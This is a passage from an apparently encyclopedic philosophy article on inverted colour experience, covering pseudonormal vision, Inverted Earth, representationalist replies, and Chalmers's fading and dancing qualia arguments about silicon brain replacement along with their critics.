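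Campbell (2000), in *Physicalism, qualia inversion, and affective states*, goes further and treats feeling as part of the character of a colour experience. If being stirred is part of seeing red, a person whose red and green were exchanged would find lettuces stirring, which would probably affect his behaviour. Campbell also argues that the other senses lack the structure that an undetectable exchange requires, and so he doubts that colours could be exchanged undetectably either. Someone who thinks such an exchange is possible can answer that the feeling accompanying red is a separate effect, which could stay attached to tomatoes after the exchange. The two sides then disagree about whether an experience could look exactly like red while feeling like green.

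### Palmer's isomorphism constraint

Palmer concluded from cases like these that behavioural methods can determine the nature of experiences only up to isomorphism, a limit he called the isomorphism constraint. An isomorphism in his sense is a one-to-one matching of two people's experiences that preserves the relations among them, such as which pairs look more alike. This is a different condition from functional isomorphism. A behavioural experiment could show that Cara, whose colours were unevenly spaced, differs from Ann, but none could tell Ann from Ben on the evenly spaced circle.

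The constraint is hard to dispute as a limit on evidence, because it follows from the condition on distances and the fact that behavioural experiments record responses to stimuli. But it doesn't show that there are any differences for experimenters to miss. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify two qualitatively different sets of experiences with all the same relations, and that Palmer has presupposed that such a case is possible. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* also denies that a scientific account of how the brain produces experience would leave room for such differences.

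Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, thinks the constraint doesn't threaten functionalists, since they argue for the same limits on outside evidence. He adds that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside the space of colours. In the four-hue circle, red and green are interchangeable if we consider only how hues resemble one another. But if a perceiver also links one of them with ripe fruit and blood, that hue has a relation the other lacks. Swapping the two hues between functional isomorphs would have to preserve those links as well.

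### Creatures with simpler colours

Shoemaker and Block both answered that the irregularities of human colour experience don't matter much. Functionalists want to say what experience is in any creature that has it. If some possible creature has a symmetrical range of colours, two such creatures could differ only in having their colour experiences swapped, and functionalism would be false of them even if no human being could be inverted. Block argued that it would be odd for our experiences to be functional states while theirs were something else.

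Shoemaker's example was a creature that sees only black, white and greys. Reversing its scale from black to white seems to preserve every difference between shades. Block preferred to imagine people almost exactly like us. Even if humans are innately willing to name light red but not light green, there could be people who find both equally natural to name.

David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have replied that every possible space of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical. Symmetrical distances for four hues are easy to write down, so Hilbert and Kalderon need a reason why no creature's experiences could be arranged that way. Their opponents must also show that exchanging qualities would make a difference, since a symmetrical space only allows the exchange to leave the relations among them unchanged. If being red is just having a certain place among the colours, as some structuralists hold,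 then Ann's red and Ben's are the same quality whenever a symmetry connects them. The argument from symmetrical creatures therefore assumes that each quality has a nature apart from its relations, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

### Exchanged pigments in the eye

A hypothesis from genetics seemed to bring the case into the actual world. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, explains it with a simple model of colour vision. The retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, which she calls R-, G- and B-cones, and each normally contains its own pigment. If r, g and b are the average responses of the cones in one area of the retina, two channels carry these values to the brain:

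C₁ = r − g and C₂ = r + g − b.

A positive C₁ goes with a reddish appearance and a negative one with a greenish appearance. C₂ does the same for yellow and blue.

Suppose that a tomato produces responses of r = 8, g = 3 and b = 2. Then C₁ is +5, and the tomato looks reddish. In some red-green colour-blind people, the R-cones contain the pigment that belongs in the G-cones. Both types of cone then respond to the tomato with 3, so C₁ is 0, as it is for everything else. In others, the G-cones contain the R-cone pigment, and C₁ is again always 0.

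According to a widely accepted model of how these conditions are inherited, both of the genes responsible can be active in one person. The pigments are then exchanged, as in the hypothetical person Palmer described. For this person, the tomato gives r = 3 and g = 8, so C₁ is −5. C₂ is still 9, because it adds r and g. Researchers call such a person pseudonormal. T. P. Piantanida estimated in 1974 that about 14 in 10,000 males are pseudonormal.

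Nida-Rümelin infers that pseudonormal people, if they exist, are inverted for red and green. The exchange of cone pigments changes which light stimulates which cones, but not the wiring from the cones to the channels, and in everyone else a negative C₁ goes with seeing green. Her argument against functionalism doesn't require that anyone is pseudonormal. She proposes that, without a strong reason, philosophers shouldn't adopt a theory that implies that a hypothesis colour scientists take seriously is incoherent or false.

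She then asks whether careful behavioural experiments could identify these people. The experiments could do so if red has innate effects on emotion or spatial perception that learning doesn't override. Otherwise, only an examination of the retina would reveal the condition. She argues that this is an empirical question, so a functionalist who treats undetectable exchange as a contradiction in terms must be wrong. Functionalists who rely on scientific psychology can still hope to find a functional difference between red and green at some later stage of processing in the brain.

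Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, accepts that pigments could be exchanged but denies that colour science shows that experiences would be exchanged too. That inference also requires phenomenal internalism, the view that what goes on inside a perceiver fixes the character of the experience. Some functionalists reject this view and hold that the red we see is a physical property of tomatoes, which different people's nervous systems can encode in different ways. On their account, a C₁ of +5 encodes the tomato's red in most of us and −5 encodes it in a pseudonormal person, but the tomato looks the same to everyone.

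Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this reply. She found it mysterious that the same physiological state would produce a sensation of red in one person and green in another, when the only difference would be in the light that caused the state and the brain has no independent access to that light. Ross answers that this is mysterious only to someone who already assumes that experience depends on the brain alone. He is right that the genetics doesn't support the assumption. But many people find the assumption natural, and showing that the alternative is coherent would not be enough to persuade them to give it up.

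The inference also requires the wiring behind the cones to develop independently of their pigments. If a growing nervous system sorted its cones by how they respond to light, it would treat a G-cone containing the R-cone pigment as an R-cone, and the exchange would not affect the channels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes it as unlikely that anyone's red and green are exchanged in this way, though it adds that the scientists' interest in the hypothesis should make some philosophers hesitate.

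### From one life to two people

Shoemaker began with a case in which the person notices the exchange. He took it from Wittgenstein, who imagined someone saying that everything red looks blue to him today and everything blue looks red. The man says the glowing coals look cold and the sky looks warm. He still understands the words as we do, so we have good reason to believe him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument from this case into four steps.

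1. A person's colours could be exchanged overnight.
2. The person could then get used to calling coals "red" again, while remembering that they used to look different.
3. The person could then forget how things used to look, and would behave just as if amnesia had struck without any exchange.
4. If this could happen part of the way through a life, a person could be in the same condition from birth and differ undetectably from other people.

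The argument is appealing because it begins with evidence anyone would accept and then removes that evidence bit by bit. Forgetting a change, such as having grown taller, doesn't usually undo it.

Dennett and others doubt that colours are like height in this respect. By the end of the second step, the person uses colour words spontaneously and correctly, going by how things look. The person's only reason to think anything is wrong is a memory, which could be mistaken. By the end of the third step, nothing seems wrong to the person, so adapting may have restored the original colour experiences. The irregularities of human colour are a problem here too, because they would keep the person's behaviour from returning completely to what it was.

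The fourth step also faces an objection from the Frege-Schlick view, named after Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick. On this view, we can compare the qualities of one person's experiences over time, but it makes no sense to compare them between people. Shoemaker had framed his functional definition of similarity only for the experiences of one person, but his four-step argument gives a reason to doubt that restriction. Suppose that Ben and Ann had matching experiences until Ben's exchange. If Ben's experiences now differ from his earlier ones, it is natural to say that they also differ from Ann's. A defender of the Frege-Schlick view has to deny both that Ben's and Ann's experiences ever matched and that they ever failed to match.

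### Inverted Earth

Block avoided the doubts about memory by changing the person's surroundings instead of the person. On Inverted Earth, every object has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants also swap their colour words, so they call their yellow sky "blue". You travel there wearing lenses that reverse colours. The two reversals cancel, so the sky looks as it always did, and you have no trouble discussing it with the locals.

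When you first arrive on Inverted Earth, you mistakenly take its yellow sky to be blue. Block argued that you would not stay mistaken for ever, using a comparison from Martin Davies. If you can recognise Margaret Thatcher and then move somewhere that has only her twin, you misidentify the twin at first, but after enough years your "That's MT" judgements are about the twin and are correct. Similarly, if you arrive on Inverted Earth at 15 and stay for fifty years, you will come to mean yellow by "blue", and your experience of the sky will represent it as yellow. Nothing inside you has changed, however, so the sky presumably still looks as it did in your childhood. The content of the experience (how it represents the world) has changed while its character has stayed the same.

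Block aimed the case partly at functionalists who define experiences by what he called "long-arm" roles, which extend into the world, rather than "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin. On the long-arm version, an experience has the character of red if red things cause it and it guides thought and action about red things. By old age, your experiences of Inverted Earth's red grass meet this condition, but the grass still looks to you the way green grass used to look.

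A traveller to Inverted Earth would notice something odd at sunset. Green objects look darker than red ones in reddish light, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a green pepper there would look darker in such light than its red counterpart does here. Block resorted to creatures whose vision doesn't have these complications. If the case needs such creatures, it no longer relies on human biology and has no obvious advantage over other imaginary cases.

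### Replies from representationalists

Representationalists hold that the content of an experience fixes its character. Both kinds of exchange threaten this view, and an exchange between people does so even if behaviour could reveal it. Ben sorts tomatoes from lettuces as well as Ann does, redness has reliably caused the same inner state in him all his life, and he means by "red" what she does, so it seems arbitrary to say that he misperceives the tomato. But if the tomato looks red to both of them, their experiences have the same content and a different character.

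A smaller difference of this kind already exists among people with normal colour vision. In 1968, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find the light that looked purely green, with no trace of blue or yellow. Their answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, Shoemaker sees no good reason to say that some of these people are right about the light and the others wrong. Such differences are easy to detect, so they don't threaten functionalism, but a representationalist has to explain them.

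Representationalists usually say that somebody is misperceiving. For Inverted Earth, they can adopt a theory on which the content of a perceptual state depends on what the state evolved to detect. Your ancestors' history doesn't change when you emigrate, so your experience of the yellow sky still represents it as blue. But this implies that you are still wrong about the sky after fifty years of getting everything right in practice. Alternatively, they can say that the look of the sky changes along with the content, and that you don't notice because the content of your memories changes too. This is consistent, but it implies that a colour can come to look like its opposite without any change in your brain, and without your ever being able to tell.

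Speaks (2009), in *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism*, shows that some such concession is unavoidable because three claims can't all be true: that a perceiver's inner nature fixes phenomenal character, that content depends on the perceiver's surroundings, and that experiences match in character exactly when they match in content. Speaks keeps the first claim, which he finds obvious but concedes isn't easy to argue for. He restricts the second so that the parts of content that affect how things look don't depend on the surroundings.

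In *An argument for the impossibility of spectrum inversion without difference in representation*, Speaks (2009) also reverses Shoemaker's strategy. He describes a man staring at an evenly lit wall. Every few seconds the man's experience changes from the character of red to that of green and then blue, yet the wall visually seems yellow to him throughout. Speaks thinks this is plainly impossible, and concludes that character can't vary within one life while content stays fixed. He then extends the argument to any two people who supposedly differ in character alone. Someone who lived long enough could resemble the first person at one stage and the second at another, so if such a difference is impossible within a life, it should be impossible between people too.

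A believer in inverted colours can reply that the man at the wall changes within seconds, and that fifty years are different. Speaks answers that if a minimum time had to pass before the same content could go with a new character, there would be an interval in which a person had vivid colour experiences that represented no colour at all. This answer assumes that content switches at a definite moment, but in the Thatcher case it is more natural to think that for some years there is no exact answer to which woman your judgements are about.

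Shoemaker wants to keep both representationalism and the possibility of inverted colours, so he proposes that experiences represent another kind of property besides colours. When part of a table is in shadow, it looks different from the rest, although you don't see the table as having two colours. Shoemaker thinks the two parts appear to have different phenomenal properties, which he came to understand as dispositions to produce certain kinds of experience in certain kinds of perceiver. A tomato can have many such dispositions at once. Ann's and Ben's experiences both correctly represent it as red, but each also represents a different phenomenal property, and the tomato has both.

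Some other philosophers say that Ann and Ben represent the same redness in two ways, as someone might think of one actor under two names, Michael Caine and Maurice Micklewhite, without realising they are the same man. Relativists say that the tomato is red for Ann and green for Ben, just as luggage on a train can be at rest for a passenger and moving for someone on the platform. Shoemaker finds relativism implausible, because if everyone's colour experiences were swapped tonight, grass would not be red tomorrow.

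All of these proposals save representationalism from the exchange, but they also weaken it as a criterion. Knowing that Ann and Ben both see a tomato as red is no longer enough to tell whether it looks alike to them. We also need to know which phenomenal property or way of representing each of them has, and on Shoemaker's account we identify phenomenal properties through the kinds of experience they produce.

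### How the tomato looks to machine D

In machine D, a tomato causes the low-voltage state that a lettuce causes in A, and that state leads to the word "red". There are two ways to build D. The first is to cross the wires inside it, so that it subtracts the long-wave signal from the medium-wave signal, and also cross the wires to the words. The second copies the pseudonormal eye by swapping the receptors' filters. The wiring from the receptors stays as it is in A, and only the wires to the words cross. If the tomato gives a long-wave reading of 8 and a medium-wave reading of 3, the subtraction gives −5 in both designs.

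The table shows whose experience D's experience of the tomato resembles, on different views of what fixes its character.

| What fixes the character | D with crossed wires | D with exchanged filters |
|---|---|---|
| Role, including links to outside objects | A's of a tomato | A's of a tomato |
| Role, from receptor signals to words only | A's of a tomato | No exact match |
| Links among inner states only | No verdict if the states are symmetrical | No verdict if the states are symmetrical |
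| The physical state | A's of a lettuce | A's of a lettuce |

As the second column shows, whether D with exchanged filters is a functional isomorph of A depends on where the role begins. If it begins with tomatoes, D is an isomorph, because red light leads to the word "red" in both. If it begins with the receptors, D is not, because A says "red" when its first receptor responds more strongly than its second, and D says it when the second responds more strongly. D's tomato state then has the causes of A's lettuce state and the effects of A's tomato state.

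The existence of pseudonormal people would not by itself refute functionalism. A functionalist who includes outside objects in functional organisation will agree that these people are organised like everyone else but deny that their colour experiences are exchanged. One who describes organisation from the receptors inward can accept the exchange but will point to a difference in organisation. To get a counterexample, a critic has to describe their organisation by its links to outside objects and also hold that phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the person.

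With its wires crossed, D matches A wherever the role begins, as long as the role includes some inputs and outputs. Someone who thinks tomatoes look different to D needs a reason to connect character with the voltage rather than with what the voltage does, and Shoemaker's four steps may seem to supply one. If we cross only the incoming wires of a perceiver like A, tomatoes look green to it and it says so. We then cross the wires to its words, and finally those to its memories and moods, which turns it into D. If these later changes affect only what it says, remembers and feels about tomatoes, they still look green to it at the end.

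A functionalist will answer that how a tomato looks depends on those links too, so its look changes back as we rewire them. D can't tell because we have also altered the memories that would reveal the change. In his dancing-qualia argument, Chalmers tries to prevent his opponents from giving this kind of reply by switching circuits within one person while leaving memory and every other link as they were.

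## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

According to the principle of organisational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences, so a perceiver built like machine D with crossed wires would see the tomato just as A does. Chalmers defends the principle by imagining that a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and asking what happens to the person's experience along the way.

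Chalmers claims only that the principle holds as a matter of natural law. His arguments start from the fact that people with brains have certain experiences. We know this from having those experiences, not by logic, so the arguments can't prove that the organisation logically guarantees any experience.

The principle also does not imply that anyone could build a silicon isomorph of a brain. Perhaps only living cells can do everything that neurons do. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could still be true in that case, because it concerns only what such isomorphs would experience if they existed. Chalmers responds in the same way to the suggestion that no computer could reproduce the workings of a neuron. A brain with inadequate chips would not be an isomorph, so its experiences would have no bearing on the principle.

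### Fading and sudden disappearance

Chalmers's argument starts with a thought experiment. Suppose you are at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Suppose also that Robot, a silicon isomorph of you, is in the same situation but experiences nothing. A surgeon begins to turn you into Robot by replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its results back again. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange signals directly, so only the edges of the silicon region need converters.

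1. Suppose that Robot is your functional isomorph and has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from you to Robot. Each has one neuron fewer than the last, and all are your functional isomorphs.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, the loss of one neuron removes a whole field of vivid experience, which is unlike anything else in the laws of nature.
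5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid, although it is rational and functions normally.
6. Rational conscious beings that function normally are not so badly wrong about their own experiences.
7. So Robot has experiences after all.

If replacing a single neuron could end your visual experience, the surgeon could turn that experience off and on by swapping the neuron for its chip and back again. Any threshold, such as 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would be arbitrary. The surgeon could even replace the crucial neuron in stages, until the difference between rich experience and none depended on a few molecules. Chalmers grants that small causes can have large effects in some physical systems, but he argues that the dependence is still continuous, so intermediate causes would have intermediate effects.

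Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, gives the counterexample of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time, until one more cut makes the vase fall. He also mentions the photoelectric effect, in which light frees an electron from a metal only if the light's frequency is above a threshold. These examples show that a gradual cause can have an all-or-nothing effect, but the effects are less abrupt than they seem. The vase passes through every height on its way to the floor, and light just above the threshold leaves the freed electron with almost no kinetic energy.

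If experience fades instead, someone about halfway through the series, whom we can call Joe, must have only faint experiences. Joe sees a tepid pink where you see bright red. He hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a slight twinge. But he is your functional isomorph, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about his head. If making a judgement is a matter of functional organisation, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. In ordinary cases of fading experience, such as falling asleep, people's abilities fade too. Joe, however, can still sort every shade that you can, although many of them look the same to him.

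Chalmers finds it very implausible that a conscious, rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. He is less troubled by Robot being wrong, since by assumption there is no conscious subject in Robot to be mistaken.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, which reasons that if removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, a single grain must be a heap. But Chalmers doesn't assume that replacing one neuron always preserves consciousness. He allows that experience could fade gradually to nothing, and objects only to what this would imply about Joe. The same reasoning applies to the nation of China, because citizens with radios could replace neurons just as chips could.

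### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument, if it works, shows that Robot has experiences, but not that tomatoes look red to Robot. Suppose they look blue. The systems in between might then see various purples, and none of them would have to be wrong about its experience. A system that sees purple where you see red calls that colour "red", as Ben did with his exchanged colours. If it says that its experience is vivid and full of distinct shades, it may well be right. Chalmers therefore needs another argument, "dancing qualia", to rule out inverted colours.

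1. Suppose that a tomato looks red to you and blue to your silicon isomorph.
2. Ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain, lead from you to the isomorph.
3. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So at some step, the systems before and after have noticeably different experiences.
4. Install in the earlier of these two systems a copy of the silicon circuit that the later one has in place of neurons. Add a switch that determines which of the two circuits drives the rest of the brain.
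5. Flipping the switch changes how the tomato looks to the subject. Flipping it back and forth makes the two colours "dance".
6. But the subject's functional organisation is just as it would have been without the flip, so the subject doesn't notice anything.
7. A rational subject who was paying attention would notice such a large change.
8. So the tomato does not look different to you and your isomorph.

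The third step relies on simple arithmetic. Let e₀ be the original experience, let e₁ to e₁₀ be the experiences after each replacement, and let δ be the largest difference that a person could fail to notice. Then

d(e₀, e₁₀) ≤ d(e₀, e₁) + d(e₁, e₂) + … + d(e₉, e₁₀).

If no step exceeded δ, the total distance would be at most 10δ. Red and blue are more than 10δ apart, so at least one step must exceed δ.

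The argument therefore can't exclude a very small exchange, such as one between dark red and a slightly darker red. Fewer, larger steps would exclude smaller exchanges, but Chalmers doesn't want to replace half the brain at once, because someone might then say that the switch creates a new person with no earlier experience to compare. He suggests that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the visual cortex, which the surgeon could replace in a single step. He also admits that the argument doesn't cover colours at the edge of vision that the subject isn't attending to, but he thinks it would be very odd if the brain's material affected only those.

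Chalmers adds that if the material of the brain mattered, your own colour experiences might be changing now, because the molecules in your neurons are constantly changing while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. You dismiss this idea because you assume that you would notice. Someone who accepts that the man with the switch could fail to notice such a change can't easily assume that they would notice it themselves. An opponent could answer that only a large change of material, such as carbon to silicon, affects experience, but would then have to explain why smaller changes don't.

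Performing the experiment would not help settle whether organisation fixes experience. Chalmers predicts that the subject would report seeing a constant red and become even more convinced that it does. But an isomorph makes the same reports whatever it experiences, so Chalmers's opponents predict this result too.

### Whether a rational person would notice

John Searle imagined a patient who finds that he is going blind as silicon replaces more of his brain. Doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. If this could happen, the patient would be right about his experience even though his spoken report was false.

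Chalmers answers that there is no room in the patient's brain for these new beliefs. His remaining neurons do just what they would have done in the original brain, where they helped to produce thoughts like "Nice basketball game". Nothing in them could correspond to horror at going blind, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are horrified. This is a good answer even for someone who doubts that silicon can support experience. Removing living tissue might remove a feeling, but it is hard to see how it could add a detailed new thought. (Searle also suggested that the silicon might gradually paralyse the patient. In that case the patient would no longer be a functional isomorph, and the principle would not apply to him.)

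So if Joe's experience has faded, he doesn't know it. People can be completely wrong about whether they can see, as in Anton syndrome, where patients are blind but insist that they aren't and may describe things that aren't there. Chalmers replies that an illness has impaired the way these patients form beliefs, while Joe reasons as well as you do. A doctor can also reveal the patient's mistake by holding up an object, whereas Joe describes every object correctly and could be wrong only about how it looks to him.

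According to Mogensen, Block rejects the claim that Joe is unimpaired. Block thinks it is natural to say that something is badly wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Chalmers had argued that these processes work as well as yours because Joe is your isomorph. He thereby assumes that only functional organisation matters to whether a mind is working properly, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, if someone fills a car's tank with water, every part of the fuel gauge moves as it should and the gauge reads "full", but it no longer shows how much petrol there is. Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable, though he still thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

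In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) also argues that healthy people can have experiences that are unavailable to their reasoning. Infants aged 6 to 11 months distinguish colours almost as well as adults. But without special training they don't use colour in reasoning, although they can use location and kind of object in similar tasks. Block concludes that they experience colour without the access to it that reasoning requires. Chalmers's claim covers only beings with the concepts they need to judge their experiences, so Block's conclusion doesn't refute it. But if Block is right, experience and thought are less closely connected than the fading argument suggests.

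Schwitzgebel (2024) points out in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument also has to persuade people who don't already trust Robot. Anyone who believed Robot when it says that it sees vivid red would not need the argument. The intended audience must therefore distrust Robot's reports but trust Joe's, although the two make the same reports for the same functional reasons.

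If Robot has no experience, you might think that a brain that is 70 per cent silicon has none either. You should then distrust that brain's reports as well as Robot's, and it is unclear why you should trust the reports of a brain that is 65 per cent silicon. You could start by trusting ordinary people's reports and end up trusting Robot's, or start by distrusting Robot's and end up distrusting ordinary people's. Schwitzgebel thinks that nothing in the set-up favours either direction.

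He also gives a simple reason why Joe might be mistaken. Suppose introspection works by querying the visual part of the brain, for example about whether a red experience is occurring. If silicon has replaced that part, it returns the same result as before, whether or not there is any red experience. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but whatever the mechanism, an isomorph's silicon parts would send it the same signals that neurons would have sent. The explanation works equally well for the man with the switch.

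Chalmers presents it as an observed fact that rational conscious beings are generally right about their experiences. But all the beings we have observed have brains made entirely of living cells. To extend the pattern to Joe, we have to assume that silicon makes no difference, which is what the intended audience doubts. Chalmers can still say that his view is simpler, because it treats you, Joe and Robot alike. Schwitzgebel grants that it is in some respects more elegant, and he has argued on other grounds for a similar conclusion. But the argument gives people who suspect that nature is untidy in this respect little reason to change their minds.

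### A change of experience and an experience of change

A different objection applies only to the dancing argument. *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) argues that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. The paper calls the man with the switch CarboBob while he is using his own visual cortex and SiliBob while he is using the silicon one. An apple looks red to CarboBob and blue to SiliBob, so the experience changes when the switch is flipped, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences the change.

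To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare how the apple looks now with how he remembers it looking. Van Heuveln and his co-authors argue that we remember a past experience by reconstructing it, using some of the same processes that produced it. SiliBob has to do this with his silicon cortex, so he remembers the apple as blue. His memory matches what he sees, so he notices no change.

They support this with a more extreme case, in which the switch instantly destroys Bob's whole brain and replaces it with a silicon copy. The new brain would be exactly as it would have been if the old one had never existed. They conclude that its owner could not notice a contrast with an experience that only the old brain had.

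SiliBob is still wrong about the past, since he believes that the apple has always looked the same to him, and it hasn't. But he can be right about how it looks to him now, whereas Joe is wrong about his present experience for as long as he exists.

In 1995, Chalmers considered the dancing argument more powerful than the fading argument, but Mogensen reports that he now thinks the fading argument is stronger. Sebastián, in *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, attributes this shift to research on change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in what they are looking at. He also describes a discussion in which Chalmers said that the massive switching in the brain could explain a momentary mistake, while the fading case requires a huge and continuing one. Sebastián doubts that change blindness is a good comparison, because people can notice those changes if they attend to the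 right feature, but the man with the switch could never notice the change in his experience.

Chalmers's change of mind matters more for whether two experiences are alike than for whether Robot is conscious. The fading argument could succeed and still leave open whether tomatoes look red or blue to Robot. If the dancing argument is weaker, then the case that functional organisation determines what an experience is like is weaker than the case that it determines whether there is an experience at all.

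### Experience with a vague boundary

Mogensen tries to resist the fading argument without denying that conscious people are good judges of their own experience. He considers theories on which consciousness is a kind of brain activity and therefore requires living brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the activity is brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it definitely doesn't hold a bronze of anyone else.

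On this account, Joe has either your vivid experience or none, and there is no definite answer as to which. He doesn't see a pale pink. Suppose there are five equally acceptable definitions of a brain, which require it to be at least 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent neurons (the figures are invented).

| Proportion of neurons | Definitions on which the system has your experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
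| 80% | 5 of 5 | It definitely has the experience |
| 55% | 3 of 5 | No definite answer |
| 35% | 1 of 5 | No definite answer |
| 20% | 0 of 5 | It definitely has no experience |

Replacing a single neuron never takes a system from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it, and no one in the series mistakes a faint experience for a vivid one. Experience fades only in the sense that, as more neurons are replaced, it becomes less and less true that the system has it.

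Joe may wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this counts against his proposal, because Chalmers's premise generalises from conscious beings we have observed, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial borderline case.

The proposal requires borderline cases of consciousness to be possible. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept. A headache can be mild, but it seems that a person either feels some pain or feels none. Mogensen replies that life evolved from single cells to people by small steps, which makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures very hard to believe. He adds that if consciousness is a kind of brain activity, it should have borderline cases, because brain activity does. Chalmers therefore can't rule out borderline cases without more or less assuming that consciousness isn't a kind of brain activity.

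Mogensen also needs an assumption about how the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Without it, the surgeon might begin by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information, and we would then expect Joe to be definitely blind but still hear the crowd and feel his headache. Since he would keep insisting that he could see, the fading argument would be as strong as before.

To prevent this, Mogensen assumes that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to an overall pattern that binds the parts together. Joe then has either your whole experience or none of it, whichever neurons the surgeon replaces first. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex are different because their overall pattern lacks visual information, which the chips still supply in Joe.

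A drawback of this holism is its implication that replacing only visual neurons could make it indefinite whether Joe has a headache, although the surgeon hasn't touched the neurons that respond to pain. But holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one time belongs to a single overall experience. It also fits theories on which a conscious state requires information to be shared widely across the brain.

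The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks instead that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. If so, holism is doubtful, and so is Chalmers's premise, because people might then have visual experiences that they couldn't introspect. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily reject this part of Mogensen's reply. But holism might be false for reasons unrelated to Lamme's theory, and then the fading argument would withstand the reply.

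### Two defences of sudden disappearance

Some philosophers believe that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can discover. On their view, replacing one particular neuron would turn a brain into something else. On the theory Mogensen is considering, vivid experience would end suddenly at that point. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left.

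An experience of a yellow uniform also represents something as bright yellow. The brain activity that carries this content could degrade while the uniform went on looking just as bright, until nothing was left to carry the content. A tiny final change would then end a vivid experience, just as a tiny reduction in pressure ends the series of sentences.

For the comparison to work, people must learn about the character of their experience mainly by attending to what it represents. This has some support, since if you try to examine your experience of a blue sky, you tend to end up looking at the sky. So Joe would find it hard to notice that his experience had degraded if it still represented the same things. But if the degradation changed what the experience was like for him, he would still be wrong about its character. Mogensen replies that this mistake would not be surprising. That may be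 true, but it weakens the claim that people are generally right about their experiences, which he meant his reply to leave intact.

Neither of Mogensen's replies implies that anyone in the series has a colour experience that differs from yours, so neither helps to defend the view that tomatoes could look blue to your isomorph.

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, use mathematics to defend sudden disappearance. They point out that the important fact about a changing system is often where it settles. In their example, as Mogensen describes it, H measures how vivid an experience is, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. H changes over time at the rate

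dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

H stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when H is 0, but an experience that starts out vivid can also settle where H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. This value exists only when L is at least −0.25, so the scale for L has to include negative numbers.

| L | Vividness at which the experience settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
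| −0.249 | 0.73 |
| −0.251 | 0 |

As L falls, the experience at first becomes only a little less vivid. After a very small further drop, the only stable level of vividness is zero, so the experience disappears.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this, beyond saying that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. He also points out that H still passes through every value on its way to zero. The equation doesn't specify a unit of time, so this could take a millisecond or a year. When L is −0.251 and H is about 0.71, H falls by less than a thousandth per unit of time, so the collapse begins very slowly. While it lasts, the subject has a fading experience and judges it to be vivid, which is the situation the defence was meant to avoid.

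### Zombies and a brain with two kinds of matter

Chalmers has also argued that zombies are metaphysically possible. Sebastián accepts that this is consistent with organisational invariance, but sees a tension between the principle and panpsychism, which Chalmers has some sympathy for as a response to the zombie argument.

Physics describes how particles behave but not what they are like in themselves. Panpsychists of the kind Sebastián considers believe that the inner nature of our particles gives rise to consciousness when the particles are properly arranged. The particles of a zombie world would behave just like ours but have a different inner nature. Panpsychists can therefore agree that zombies are conceivable and still hold that consciousness belongs to the physical world.

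However, if zombie particles are possible, some world could contain them alongside particles like ours. Sebastián imagines that Marta lives in such a world, has a brain made of particles like ours, and has a terrible headache. A surgeon installs a physical duplicate of the circuit responsible for her pain, made of zombie particles, and a switch between the two circuits. When the surgeon switches to the duplicate, Marta's pain stops, but she doesn't notice any change. According to the dancing argument, cases like this are too implausible to accept. If so, they also count against panpsychism. Panpsychists can't use physical evidence to show that our world isn't like Marta's, because the two worlds would be physically indistinguishable.

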